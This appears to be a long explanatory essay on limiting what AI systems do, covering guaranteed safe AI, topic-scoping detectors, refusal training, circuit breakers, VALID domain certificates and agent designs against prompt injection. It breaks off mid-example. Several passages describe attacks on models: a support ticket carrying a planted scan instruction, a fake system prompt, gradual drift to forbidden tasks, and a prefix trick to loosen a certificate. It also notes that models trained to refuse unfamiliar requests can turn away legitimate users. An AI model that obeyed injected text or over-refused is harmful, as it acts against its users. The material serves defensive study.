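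The first theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, the result requires a δ below 0.5 and the estimate is less accurate. With a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest error for an event with a probability of 50% rises from about 7 percentage points to about 12. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of simpler goals can replace the requirement that the agent be good at every goal of a given depth.

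These theorems concern agents that pursue goals. A detector just reads a request and returns a verdict, so applying the results to detectors is only an analogy, though it fits the port script in one respect. The IT tool's address check resembles a one-step goal because the right verdict depends on facts already on record. A safeguard against harm from any request is more like an agent with deep goals, since the harm may come many steps after the answer.

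The analogy breaks down because the theorem requires an agent to do well at a whole class of goals, including the experimenter's peculiar bets, while a detector can score well on average just by learning which wording tends to accompany malice. So the theorem doesn't prove that a general detector needs a model of consequences. But the result about rare events is a reason for caution, because malicious requests are rare too, and a detector with good overall accuracy may have learned very little about them.

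### Proving safety relative to a model

Some researchers want to write the world model down so that people can inspect it and prove things about it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such approaches, each with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a numerical bound on the risk that it doesn't.

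Testing can't rule out failures nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

The company could specify that its IT tool must never contact an address outside the list. A verifier can check that from the tool's code and the list, without knowing anything about the machines at those addresses. If the company adds that no scan may crash a machine, the verifier also needs a model of how each machine reacts to a scan. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that without a world model, a verifier can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what the outputs lead to.

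They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and find several obstacles to specifying this:

- Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model.
- "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about whether a given person has come to harm.
- A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs.
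- A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases and then fail once a system optimises for it.

When a service has only one task, its developers can often define safety to fit its context. For an automated vehicle, the definition could include traffic rules. For automated medical research, it could limit how dangerous the proposed molecules may be.

Even in narrow settings, the world model often has to include people, which is a problem for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest that the model should instead contain a set of possible human actions, without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of these actions the person takes.

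A safeguard can ignore people's purposes only if the actions it permits are acceptable for every purpose. The IT tool's address check meets this condition because it lets the tool contact only the company's machines, whether an employee is diligent, careless or planning a theft. A general assistant can't meet it without refusing a great deal. No verifier can prove that giving a user a port script is harmless if the user might do anything with it, including breaking into a system.

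A proof also depends on how long the world model stays accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. A single scan of a known network is therefore much easier to guarantee than a long project.

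### Models that err on the side of caution

No model of a real system is exact, so supporters of guaranteed safe AI rely on sound overapproximations, which are models that include everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gives the example of a model that specifies only an upper limit, such as that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The limit can be correct even if the model doesn't predict the temperature. If it is correct, and a verifier shows that a system is safe at every temperature below 50, then the system is safe at the actual temperature.

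Ammann applies this to screening DNA before a machine synthesises it. She argues that a guarantee requires much less than predicting what a virus does, which critics of such screening say would take a simulation of an entire human body. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The verifier would treat any virus it can't rule out this way as a possible threat.

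Ammann acknowledges that this rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies. Many of them use a modified virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, which is the ability the rule tests for. A weaker test that flagged anything binding to those surface proteins would also catch many ordinary drugs. To recover some of the useful sequences, she proposes building a collection of antibodies that neutralise the possible threats. A synthesis machine would then block only fragments that no antibody in the collection neutralises. She accepts that all this is beyond current capabilities.

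A sound overapproximation accepts false positives to avoid false negatives. If the model really is sound, it misses no infectious virus, but its false positives can do serious harm, because it may block a therapy that a patient needs. It also covers only the harm in its specification. A sequence that codes for a poison could pass, since a poison doesn't have to infect anyone.

The screen checks the ordered sequence, so it doesn't depend on what the customer intends. A hospital and an attacker who order the same sequence get the same result, and neither can change it by making up a story. Screening still requires answering a very hard question about proteins, but the evidence is in the sequence.

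### How far such models can reach

Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. But she argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, especially if AI systems help experts write the models.

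Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, rejects even the narrower claim, calling it "risible" to suggest that sound overapproximations can be feasible and still tight enough to be useful. A model that allows for every possible event is easy to make sound, but relying on it would rule out nearly every action. He also objects that advocates use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He wants a demonstration project and says that further papers won't persuade him.

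One critic's complaint about shifting between domains seems fair to me, and it also applies to advocates of any narrow safeguard, since proofs about a power grid don't make a chatbot safer. Another critic asks for an estimate of how much economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify it. Even if narrow applications covered most useful work, they would protect against misuse only if someone refused by all of them had no general assistant to ask instead.

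Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, draws a different conclusion from the difficulty of modelling people. He starts with how engineers come to trust a machine. They test it to confirm a theory of how it works, and the theory then covers cases they haven't tested. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it rarely leaves its rails, so engineers can leave streets, fields and beaches out of its safety case. They have no such theory for a large neural network, only billions of connection weights. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Users who check 120 products and find them all correct have learned only about those 120.

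This overstates the case against testing. Testing a random sample of the requests that people send gives a good estimate of how often the system fails on similar requests. The argument is much stronger when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker's requests aren't a random sample.

Worden concludes that developers should enclose a neural network in a guardrail that can veto its outputs, and that the guardrail needs a world model. Most work on world models concerns physical events, such as whether a robot's movement will knock something over. But an AI system's unforeseen effects often involve people, so he argues that the guardrail must also model the social world and people's minds. He wants engineers to build this model from conventional software or symbolic AI, because a neural network would bring back the original problem.

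Ammann leaves chatbots out because she thinks formally specifying safety is intractable in a domain as open as natural language, while Worden wants to extend the world model to cover people. Worden's requirement is hard to avoid for a guardrail that has to veto anything harmful, but nobody in this dispute offers a sound model of human psychology that could meet it. The requirement matters much less for the IT tool, which operates within narrow limits and whose model includes only the login and the permission record from the social world.

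### What Safeguarded AI planned and what it has shown

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions in one application and keep that system within agreed limits.

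Under the plan, researchers would first build a language and software for writing models and checking proofs. A single large team would then adapt frontier AI to produce the models and to train controllers that a verifier could check. Finally, other teams would apply the results. By the end, Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate a system that performed better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids or managing clinical trials.

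ARIA cancelled the second part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought general models would soon gain many of the abilities he had wanted a dedicated team to develop, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems as well, although existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were meant to show that people could deploy AI through a restricted interface with far less risk than through a general chat interface. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available, and ARIA dropped the phase because it now considers that assumption false. A restricted service can still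 be safe in itself, but it does much less to prevent misuse when the same person can get help from an unrestricted one.

A second version of the plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who had taken over as director, reports that the £18 million intended for the cancelled part went to the software tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

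One project Dalrymple had in mind was a formally verified firewall for the kind of open-internet connections that power grids and water systems use. It would protect a network without judging anyone's intent. An intruder could still get a port-scanning script from a general assistant, but the scan would be less likely to reveal a way in.

Some evidence suggests that this part can work. In an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But this was conventional software with a precise specification, and Ammann acknowledges that the effort such proofs require has grown quickly with the size of the system. The current programme depends on AI now being able to do much of this work.

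Safeguarded AI's own results are more preliminary. ARIA reports that a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising applications. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. A September 2026 copy of ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some theory projects as closed and others as active, with funding for cybersecurity still open. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in the May 2026 plan convincing demonstrations are still work to be done. The programme hasn't yet produced the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, nor has it shown that one is impossible.

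### When a small model goes out of date

Suppose the company sells a branch office, and the office's addresses go to the buyer. If nobody updates the address list, the IT tool will scan the buyer's machines and return an ordinary-looking result. It gives no warning because it only checks the request against the list, and the request still matches.

A change of users can do the same damage. If the company opens the tool to its customers and copies an employee's permissions to each new account, logins and lookups still work, but no manager has assessed the new users. The record keeps the same format but no longer reflects the judgment that made it useful.

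Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated vehicles. A million miles without an accident is good evidence of safety only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to the vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them, the evidence may no longer apply. They recommend that designers record the conditions under which a model is valid and make it possible to monitor the model while the system runs.

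Ammann proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup system when they disagree. The IT tool could have a simple version of this: if the list describes a machine as a printer and the scan finds another company's web server, the tool should stop and alert someone. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless for anyone who had a real guarantee. This is a good reply to anyone who claims certainty about the world, but a monitor is still useful when the guarantee depends on a model, which may be wrong.

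A monitor can detect only changes that affect the data it receives. The sale of the branch office would probably show up in the first scan, but an employee's decision last week to steal the company's data would not. The employee still logs in from the same account and asks to scan a range on the list, and the machines respond just as the model predicts.

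## Keeping a model inside a stated domain

The model behind an airline's booking assistant can write port-scanning scripts, even if the airline has no use for them. To prevent this, the airline has to turn a phrase such as "flights and bookings" into a restriction that software can enforce. It can put a detector in front of the model, train the model to decline other subjects, or use a method that proves an upper limit on how likely the model is to give certain answers.

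### Comparing each request with the system prompt

Before a product launches, its deployer has no record of what users will ask. A team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency got round this by having a language model invent the requests, as *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* describes. The work had three steps:

1. The team wrote down what counts as off-topic, along with awkward cases such as very short prompts, prompts in several languages and attempts to get round the rules.
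2. GPT-4o wrote system prompts for imaginary products, and both on-topic and off-topic user prompts to go with them. The team varied the subject, length and style, and added random words to the instructions to get more variety. This produced more than 2 million pairs of prompts, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.
3. The team trained two small classifiers on a subset of the pairs. Each takes a system prompt and a user prompt, and returns the probability that the user prompt is off-topic.

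Both classifiers take the system prompt and the user's prompt as inputs, so the same classifier can serve an airline and a hospital without retraining. One is a cross-encoder, which processes the two prompts as a single text. The other is a bi-encoder, which converts each prompt into numbers separately and compares the results. Both take about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest graphics card.

The team compared them with simpler methods on 17,201 invented pairs that it had kept out of the training data:

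| Method | Alarms that were correct | Off-topic prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse | 94% | 97% |
| Similarity to six labelled examples | 94% | 63% |
| Similarity to the system prompt | 97% | 42% |

The last method measures how close a user prompt is in meaning to the system prompt and flags it if the two are too far apart. It probably does badly because a legitimate question can be very different from a page of instructions, so the threshold has to be lenient.

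Half of the invented prompts were off-topic, and the gap between 99% and 95% in the first column would widen if fewer were. If only 5% were off-topic and the error rates stayed the same, about 84% of the cross-encoder's alarms would be correct, compared with about 50% of GPT-4o mini's.

The team also tested whether the classifiers would stop harmful requests by pairing prompts from safety benchmarks with random system prompts from its own data. On HarmBench, one of these benchmarks, the bi-encoder flagged 99% of the prompts and the cross-encoder flagged 83%. Almost all HarmBench prompts are harmful, so these figures don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers would have blocked.

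JailbreakBench, another benchmark, includes both harmful and harmless prompts. The bi-encoder flagged 82% of the harmful prompts, and 84% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, it flagged only about 16% of the harmless ones. That is a good result for a harm detector but a strange one for a scope check, because a harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too. The classifier may have been responding partly to harmful wording.

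The agency has used the off-topic detector internally since September 2024. Each product's owner chooses the probability above which the detector blocks a request, typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

### A guard model for one deployment

A deployer with some real traffic can instead train a detector on its own rules. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *Fence* at JPMorgan Chase, for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They had plenty of legitimate user queries but few off-topic ones, so they used a language model to write more off-topic examples.

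This creates a problem. If every legitimate example comes from a customer and every off-topic one from a machine, a guard model may simply learn to recognise machine writing. Fence reduces the difference with a loop of three language models, modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another can't detect:

1. A generator receives some real queries and a written description of the permitted topics. It writes off-topic queries, either from scratch or by altering real ones.
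2. A discriminator receives one real query and one invented query, decides which is which, and gives its reasons. It doesn't judge whether either is off-topic.
3. An optimizer uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch has fewer of the features that gave the last one away.

The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the optimizer finds little left to improve. The team had to keep the discriminator's instructions fixed. When those instructions could change too, the discriminator drifted toward detecting harmful content, because all the invented queries broke the rules and all the real ones were harmless.

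Lakara and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 250 real and 250 invented queries. Their test set contained only real queries, of which people had labelled 154 as legitimate and 46 as off-topic. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, so the smaller group counts as much as the larger. The last row shows calculated scores for a product with no guard.

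| Guard | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained with the full loop | 0.66 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on a single round of invented queries | 0.45 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.44 | 77% |
| Approving every query | 0.44 | 77% |

The loop clearly helped, but the result is still poor. The best guard's two scores imply that it caught roughly half of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about one in six legitimate ones. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, so a careful engineer might have got better results from it.

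The Singapore classifiers did far better, though on invented prompts. The tests used different products and aren't strictly comparable, but real customers' off-topic queries are probably much closer to the permitted subject than a request for a Python program is to healthcare policy. A second Fence guard, designed to detect attempts to override a financial search engine's instructions, reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on real queries, perhaps because such attempts are easier to recognise. All the test data are internal to the bank, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

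### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A detector doesn't change the model, so the model can still fulfill a malicious request that gets past the detector. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) proposes changing the model itself so that, in high-stakes uses, it knows only what its application requires. Passive scoping does this by making the model generally incapable of anything outside a list of what it should be able to do, while active scoping removes only the abilities on a list of what it should not be able to do.

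A permitted list has an advantage over a forbidden list when nobody can foresee every danger. An airline with a forbidden list would have to think of port scripts, tax fraud and every other unwanted subject, while a permitted list blocks anything the airline didn't think of. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues make the same argument from information security, where a well-run system blocks access by default.

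A permitted list would be far too long for a general assistant, but a forbidden list leaves all other uses intact. scasper doesn't want every system to be narrow. His example of a forbidden ability is producing pornographic deepfakes of real people, which an image model can lack and still be useful. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* applies a forbidden list before training, by removing material relevant to biological weapons from the model's training data.

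Teaching a model to decline a request does not necessarily remove its ability to fulfil it. A model that has learned to answer "I cannot answer that" may still be able to write a script that scans a network, and a clever prompt may get it to do so. Most experiments on restricting models to a domain have tested refusal, which is easier to achieve than removing the ability.

### Training a model to refuse everything else

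Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to make a model answer permitted tasks and refuse all others. They usually trained on 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 irrelevant ones, and then tested the model on irrelevant tasks of kinds it had not met in training. The methods work as follows:

- A system prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to refuse the rest. It requires no training, and the other methods use it as well.
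- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer to permitted requests and "I cannot answer that" to irrelevant ones.
- Preference training shows the model both an answer and a refusal for each request, and teaches it to favour the appropriate one.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a request, then decides whether to accept. The model itself doesn't change.
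- Circuit breakers change the model's internal activity on irrelevant requests so much that it can no longer produce a sensible answer.

Circuit breakers were originally a defence against harmful requests. If r is the model's internal representation of a request before training and r′ is the representation afterwards, the method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

for permitted requests: ‖r − r′‖²

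for irrelevant requests: max(0, cos(r, r′))

The first term is small when the representation of a permitted request barely changes. The second is zero when the new representation of an irrelevant request is at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the old one. The model's output then becomes incoherent. In one example, a model limited to sentiment analysis answered a request for a letter to a younger self with "words words TV, words TV". An airline would need to catch such output and replace it with a polite refusal.

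The researchers tested the methods on Mistral 7B with two scopes. The language scope permitted six kinds of task, such as summarising and sentiment analysis, and used maths and program execution as irrelevant examples. The maths scope reversed these roles. In both cases, the unfamiliar requests were general questions and everyday instructions, such as asking for a recipe. The table gives the share of requests the model refused.

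| Method | Language scope: permitted | Language scope: unfamiliar | Maths scope: permitted | Maths scope: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

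Every trained method refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds it had trained on, so unfamiliar kinds are a better test. In the language scope, supervised fine-tuning did worse on unfamiliar kinds than the system prompt alone. The model had been trained to refuse only maths and program execution, and apparently learned to refuse those rather than everything outside its scope. Supervised fine-tuning did better in the maths scope, where the irrelevant examples came from six kinds of task.

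Yunis and colleagues tested this directly by drawing a fixed number of irrelevant examples from more and more kinds of task. Circuit breakers generally did better than supervised fine-tuning when the examples had little variety. With a lot of variety, fine-tuning improved greatly and circuit breakers sometimes got worse, perhaps because it is difficult to push many different representations away from their old directions at once.

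The permitted list therefore still depends on a forbidden list. A developer can state the scope as "flights and bookings and nothing else", but the model learns the boundary from examples of what is outside it. An airline can easily collect varied examples, since public datasets are full of recipes, poems and programming questions. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are scarce. Circuit breakers are also hard to tune, because small changes in training length can make a large difference.

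Fine-tuning is weaker against users who try to get around the limit. The researchers tried several attacks, including a fake second system prompt and a conversation that moved from a permitted task to a forbidden one. Circuit breakers and probes resisted these better than fine-tuning, but no method came close to stopping every attack. A comparison of the models' internal activity suggests why circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the representation only near the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed it throughout, which leaves an attacker fewer places to exploit.

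Delcourt and colleagues found similar results in a smaller experiment, in which they tried to limit two small Llama 3.2 models to questions about science and technology. System prompts were unreliable, but simple probes identified which questions were within the domain with more than 90% accuracy. The untrained models answered only 33% and 48% of the science questions correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about capable assistants. Yunis and colleagues also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and newer, larger ones may follow a system prompt more reliably.

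### What a domain certificate promises

Detectors and training offer no guarantee against new attacks. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on what the model writes that holds for every possible prompt.

Let L(y | x) be the probability that a model L gives the answer y to the prompt x. The model has an atomic certificate for y, with limit ε_y, if

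L(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

An atomic certificate bounds the probability of one exact answer, y. If y is a particular port script and the bound ε_y is one in a billion, no prompt can make the model produce that script with a higher probability.

A domain certificate covers a whole set F of forbidden answers with a single limit ε:

L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F

F can exclude some answers that fall outside the domain. To decide which, Emde and colleagues suggest that a deployer ask whether anyone would want to extract an answer and whether it could harm somebody. A medical chatbot that repeats "The sky is blue" has left its domain, but the deployer can leave that answer out of F because nobody gains or suffers by it. Instructions for tax fraud belong in F. A deployer might also include a love poem, though it is harmless, because requests for free poetry use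 up computing power.

Nobody can list every forbidden answer in F, so in practice the deployer checks the limit for each answer in a sample.

### How VALID enforces the limit

VALID, the method that Emde and colleagues use to obtain certificates, adds a second and much smaller language model, the guide G. Its developers train it from scratch on text from the permitted domain only. An airline's guide would learn from booking conversations and would never have come across a port script. VALID handles each request as follows:

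1. The main model L drafts an answer y to the prompt x.
2. VALID counts the tokens in the draft, which are the words or pieces of words that the model works with. Call this number N.
3. The guide computes G(y), the probability that it would have written the same text. It doesn't receive the prompt.
4. VALID accepts the draft if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a number that the deployer chooses.
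5. If the draft fails, the main model tries again, up to T times in total. After T failures, the system declines to answer.

The test in step 4 compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the draft. If the main model assigns it a much higher probability than the guide does, the draft probably comes from outside the domain. The threshold grows with N because the difference between the models accumulates with each token.

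Any draft that passes has L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The system has at most T chances to produce it, so the probability that the whole system M gives the answer y is limited by:

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can break the limit, however long an attacker searches.

A small example has two drafts of ten tokens each, one about a flight change and one containing a short port-scanning command. In this example, k is 2, T is 1, and every token has the same probability. The per-token probabilities come from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

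| | Flight change | Port-scanning command |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, main model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token, guide | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token (at most 2² = 4 allowed) | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the whole draft, main model | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| Limit on the whole draft | about 10^-7 | about 10^-14 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The limit for the flight change is higher than the main model's own probability, so it has no effect. The limit for the command is about 10,000 times lower.

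An attacker could look for a prompt that gets the command accepted, but that prompt would have to make the main model less likely to write the command. The ratio per token would have to fall from 10 to 4, so the main model's probability would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.04 per token. The model would then write the whole command with a probability of only 0.04^10, or about 10^-14, which is again the limit.

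Short answers are a weak point because the limit hardly restricts them. In this example, the limit for a single-token answer is 4%.

### What the certificate costs and covers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama 3 8B as its main model and a guide about forty times smaller. The forbidden answers came from a general question-and-answer dataset on other subjects, such as geography.

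When k was set so that VALID rejected 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the forbidden answers in each of the three domains had a limit below 10^-10. A domain certificate is harder to obtain because it depends on the worst case in the sample. For the medical system, getting a certificate with an ε of 10^-5 meant that VALID refused about 15% of legitimate answers with a single draft. Allowing more drafts reduced the refusals and only slightly loosened the limit.

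They also measured the loss on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. An answer counted only if it was correct and VALID accepted it.

| Certificate | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| ε = 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| ε = 10^-10 | 47.7% |

The stricter certificate therefore loses about a third of the correct answers. How strict a deployer has to be depends on traffic. In an example from the paper, a service handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. This requires an ε of roughly 10^-9, which is much closer to the end of the table where more correct answers are lost.

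Even this calculation is too generous if there is more than one forbidden answer. The certificate limits the probability of each answer separately, so with 1,000 forbidden answers, the chance of getting one of them could be up to 1,000 times ε. A port script can have a vast number of versions that differ only in variable names. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all of F isn't feasible. This seems to me the main gap between what they prove and what a deployer wants, since an airline wants to know how likely its assistant is to produce any working script.

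The inequality holds for any guide, but it keeps a subject out only if the guide assigns low probability to text on that subject. The guide also scores answers without their questions. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is a correct reply when someone asks a tax chatbot how often a tax report is due, but the same reply would probably pass if the user had asked how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers would help, because the text the guide scores would then include the word "shower".

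A user could also tell the model to begin its answer with a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability, hoping to offset the low probability of the forbidden text that follows. The user would have to find such a string without access to the guide's probabilities. If the user succeeded, the limit would still hold, but it would be looser for that answer.

### Malicious requests inside the domain

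Suppose a man asks the airline's assistant when his former wife's flight lands, because he wants to be waiting for her. The assistant is meant to give flight times, so a detector that compares the question with the system prompt should let it through, and a model trained to stay on the subject has learned to answer it. VALID wouldn't block the reply either, because the guide model would assign it a high probability.

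The high detection rates for harmful prompts in the Singapore tests don't count against this, because the team paired those prompts with random system prompts. A question about poisons is off-topic for a tax adviser but may be normal for a medical chatbot, whether a nurse, a worried parent or a poisoner asks it.

Emde and colleagues warn that VALID's small guide may also fail to distinguish sentences that are similar in form but opposite in meaning. A medical guide might therefore assign a fatal dose about the same probability as a safe one.

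How much this matters depends on the domain. The harm someone can do with ordinary answers about flights is mostly limited to passengers and their bookings, but ordinary answers about medicine or network administration can be used to do far more harm. For example, a certificate for the company's internal IT tool would have to permit the port script.

Restricting the domain still makes the remaining problem smaller. The airline can make a fairly short list of ways to misuse a booking assistant and deal with each. In the case of the man at the airport, it can limit the assistant's actions so that it looks up only bookings that belong to the logged-in customer. The airline then doesn't need to judge the man's motives.

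### Scopes that are too loose or too tight

All three mechanisms enforce the scope the deployer gives them. If the airline writes "help travellers with anything they need on their trip", a user can ask for a script that scans a hotel's network for hidden cameras. The request fits that scope, but the script would work just as well on an office network. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* acknowledges that "off-topic" means little when a system prompt is as open as "Chat about anything".

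With fine-tuning and VALID, the scope depends on the training examples, and mistakes there are harder to notice. If the airline trains its guide on old chat logs in which staff helped passengers with their laptops, the guide will assign a higher probability to answers about laptops, and the limit on such answers will be looser.

A request can also be within scope but impossible for the product to answer. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that closely resemble a document's content but that the document doesn't answer. A passenger might ask about travelling with a parrot when the airline's pet policy mentions only cats and dogs. A topic check would approve the question, and the model might then invent a rule.

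A detector can also wrongly reject legitimate requests that the deployer didn't foresee. For example, a passenger may ask whether their insulin pump can go through the airport scanner, and the detector may reject this as a medical question. The airline's tests may not reveal the problem. If the designers never thought of insulin pumps, the invented training and test data probably don't include them, and the measured false positive rate won't account for such requests.

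Training can make this worse. Yunis and colleagues count every refusal of an unfamiliar request as a success, which is reasonable in their experiment because all those requests were irrelevant. In a real product, some unfamiliar requests come from passengers with unusual but legitimate problems, and a model trained to refuse whatever it doesn't recognise will turn them away.

The Singapore team recommends labelling a sample of real queries after launch and retraining the detector on them. This works for common needs but can miss rare ones. Fence used 250 real queries for its off-topic guard, and a random sample of that size has only about a 2.5% chance of including a need that arises once in 10,000 requests. The airline would do better to sample the requests that its assistant refused, because these include all the wrongly refused ones.

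## Limiting the actions an agent can take

Restricting an airline's assistant to the subject of flights limits what it writes. But if it can also change bookings, issue refunds and send emails, it can do harm without leaving that subject. A system that can take such actions is called an agent, and the functions it can call to take them are its tools.

### Instructions that no user wrote

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them against its user's wishes. This works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material as the same kind of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

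Suppose the company's internal IT tool can read support tickets as well as run scans. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, and one ticket contains the sentence "Please also scan the addresses below." A colleague may have written it in good faith, or an intruder may have. The employee's login doesn't show which, because the employee didn't write the sentence. The agent would have to judge the intent of an author it can't identify, and do the same for every file it opens.

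Ignoring all such instructions isn't a good solution either. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells visitors to log in first. An agent that ignores this can't buy anything. The paper adds that the same instruction may be trustworthy in an official part of a page and suspect in a user's review.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. Detectors and extra training make attacks harder, but they can fail on an input nobody anticipated. The paper's judgment rests partly on experience with image classifiers, which altered pictures can still fool after more than a decade of research.

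"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that designers can secure an agent built for one application, even if the model inside it remains vulnerable. Its rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The agent then doesn't need to work out which texts are malicious, because the design treats all of them as potentially malicious. The paper describes six ways to follow the rule, and the three below range from very strict to fairly flexible.

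### Choosing from a fixed list

An action selector lets the model choose actions but not read their results. In a customer-service chatbot, it works as follows:

1. The designers write a list of permitted actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or pointing the customer to the password settings.
2. The model reads the customer's message and picks an action from the list.
3. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the customer the result, which the model never sees.

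Hidden instructions in an order record can't affect the model, so nobody has to judge who wrote the record or why. The customer's intent matters less too, as long as every action on the list is safe to offer to any logged-in customer.

An agent limited to a fixed list of actions can do only what its designers foresaw, and it can't use one result to decide what to do next. For example, a booking agent can show a passenger two fares but can't read the conditions and recommend one. It may also pick the wrong action, such as cancelling a booking that the passenger only wanted to check. Someone who has stolen a passenger's password can also use every action on the list.

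### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Plan-then-execute lets the model read results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, John Doe:

1. The model reads the user's instruction and writes a plan, which is to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address.
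2. Software outside the model stores the plan and blocks any action that isn't in it.
3. The assistant reads the calendar, and the model writes the email.
4. The software sends the email to the address in the plan.

If u is the user's instruction and d is the material that the agent reads, the design works like this:

actions = f(u)

content of those actions = g(u, d)

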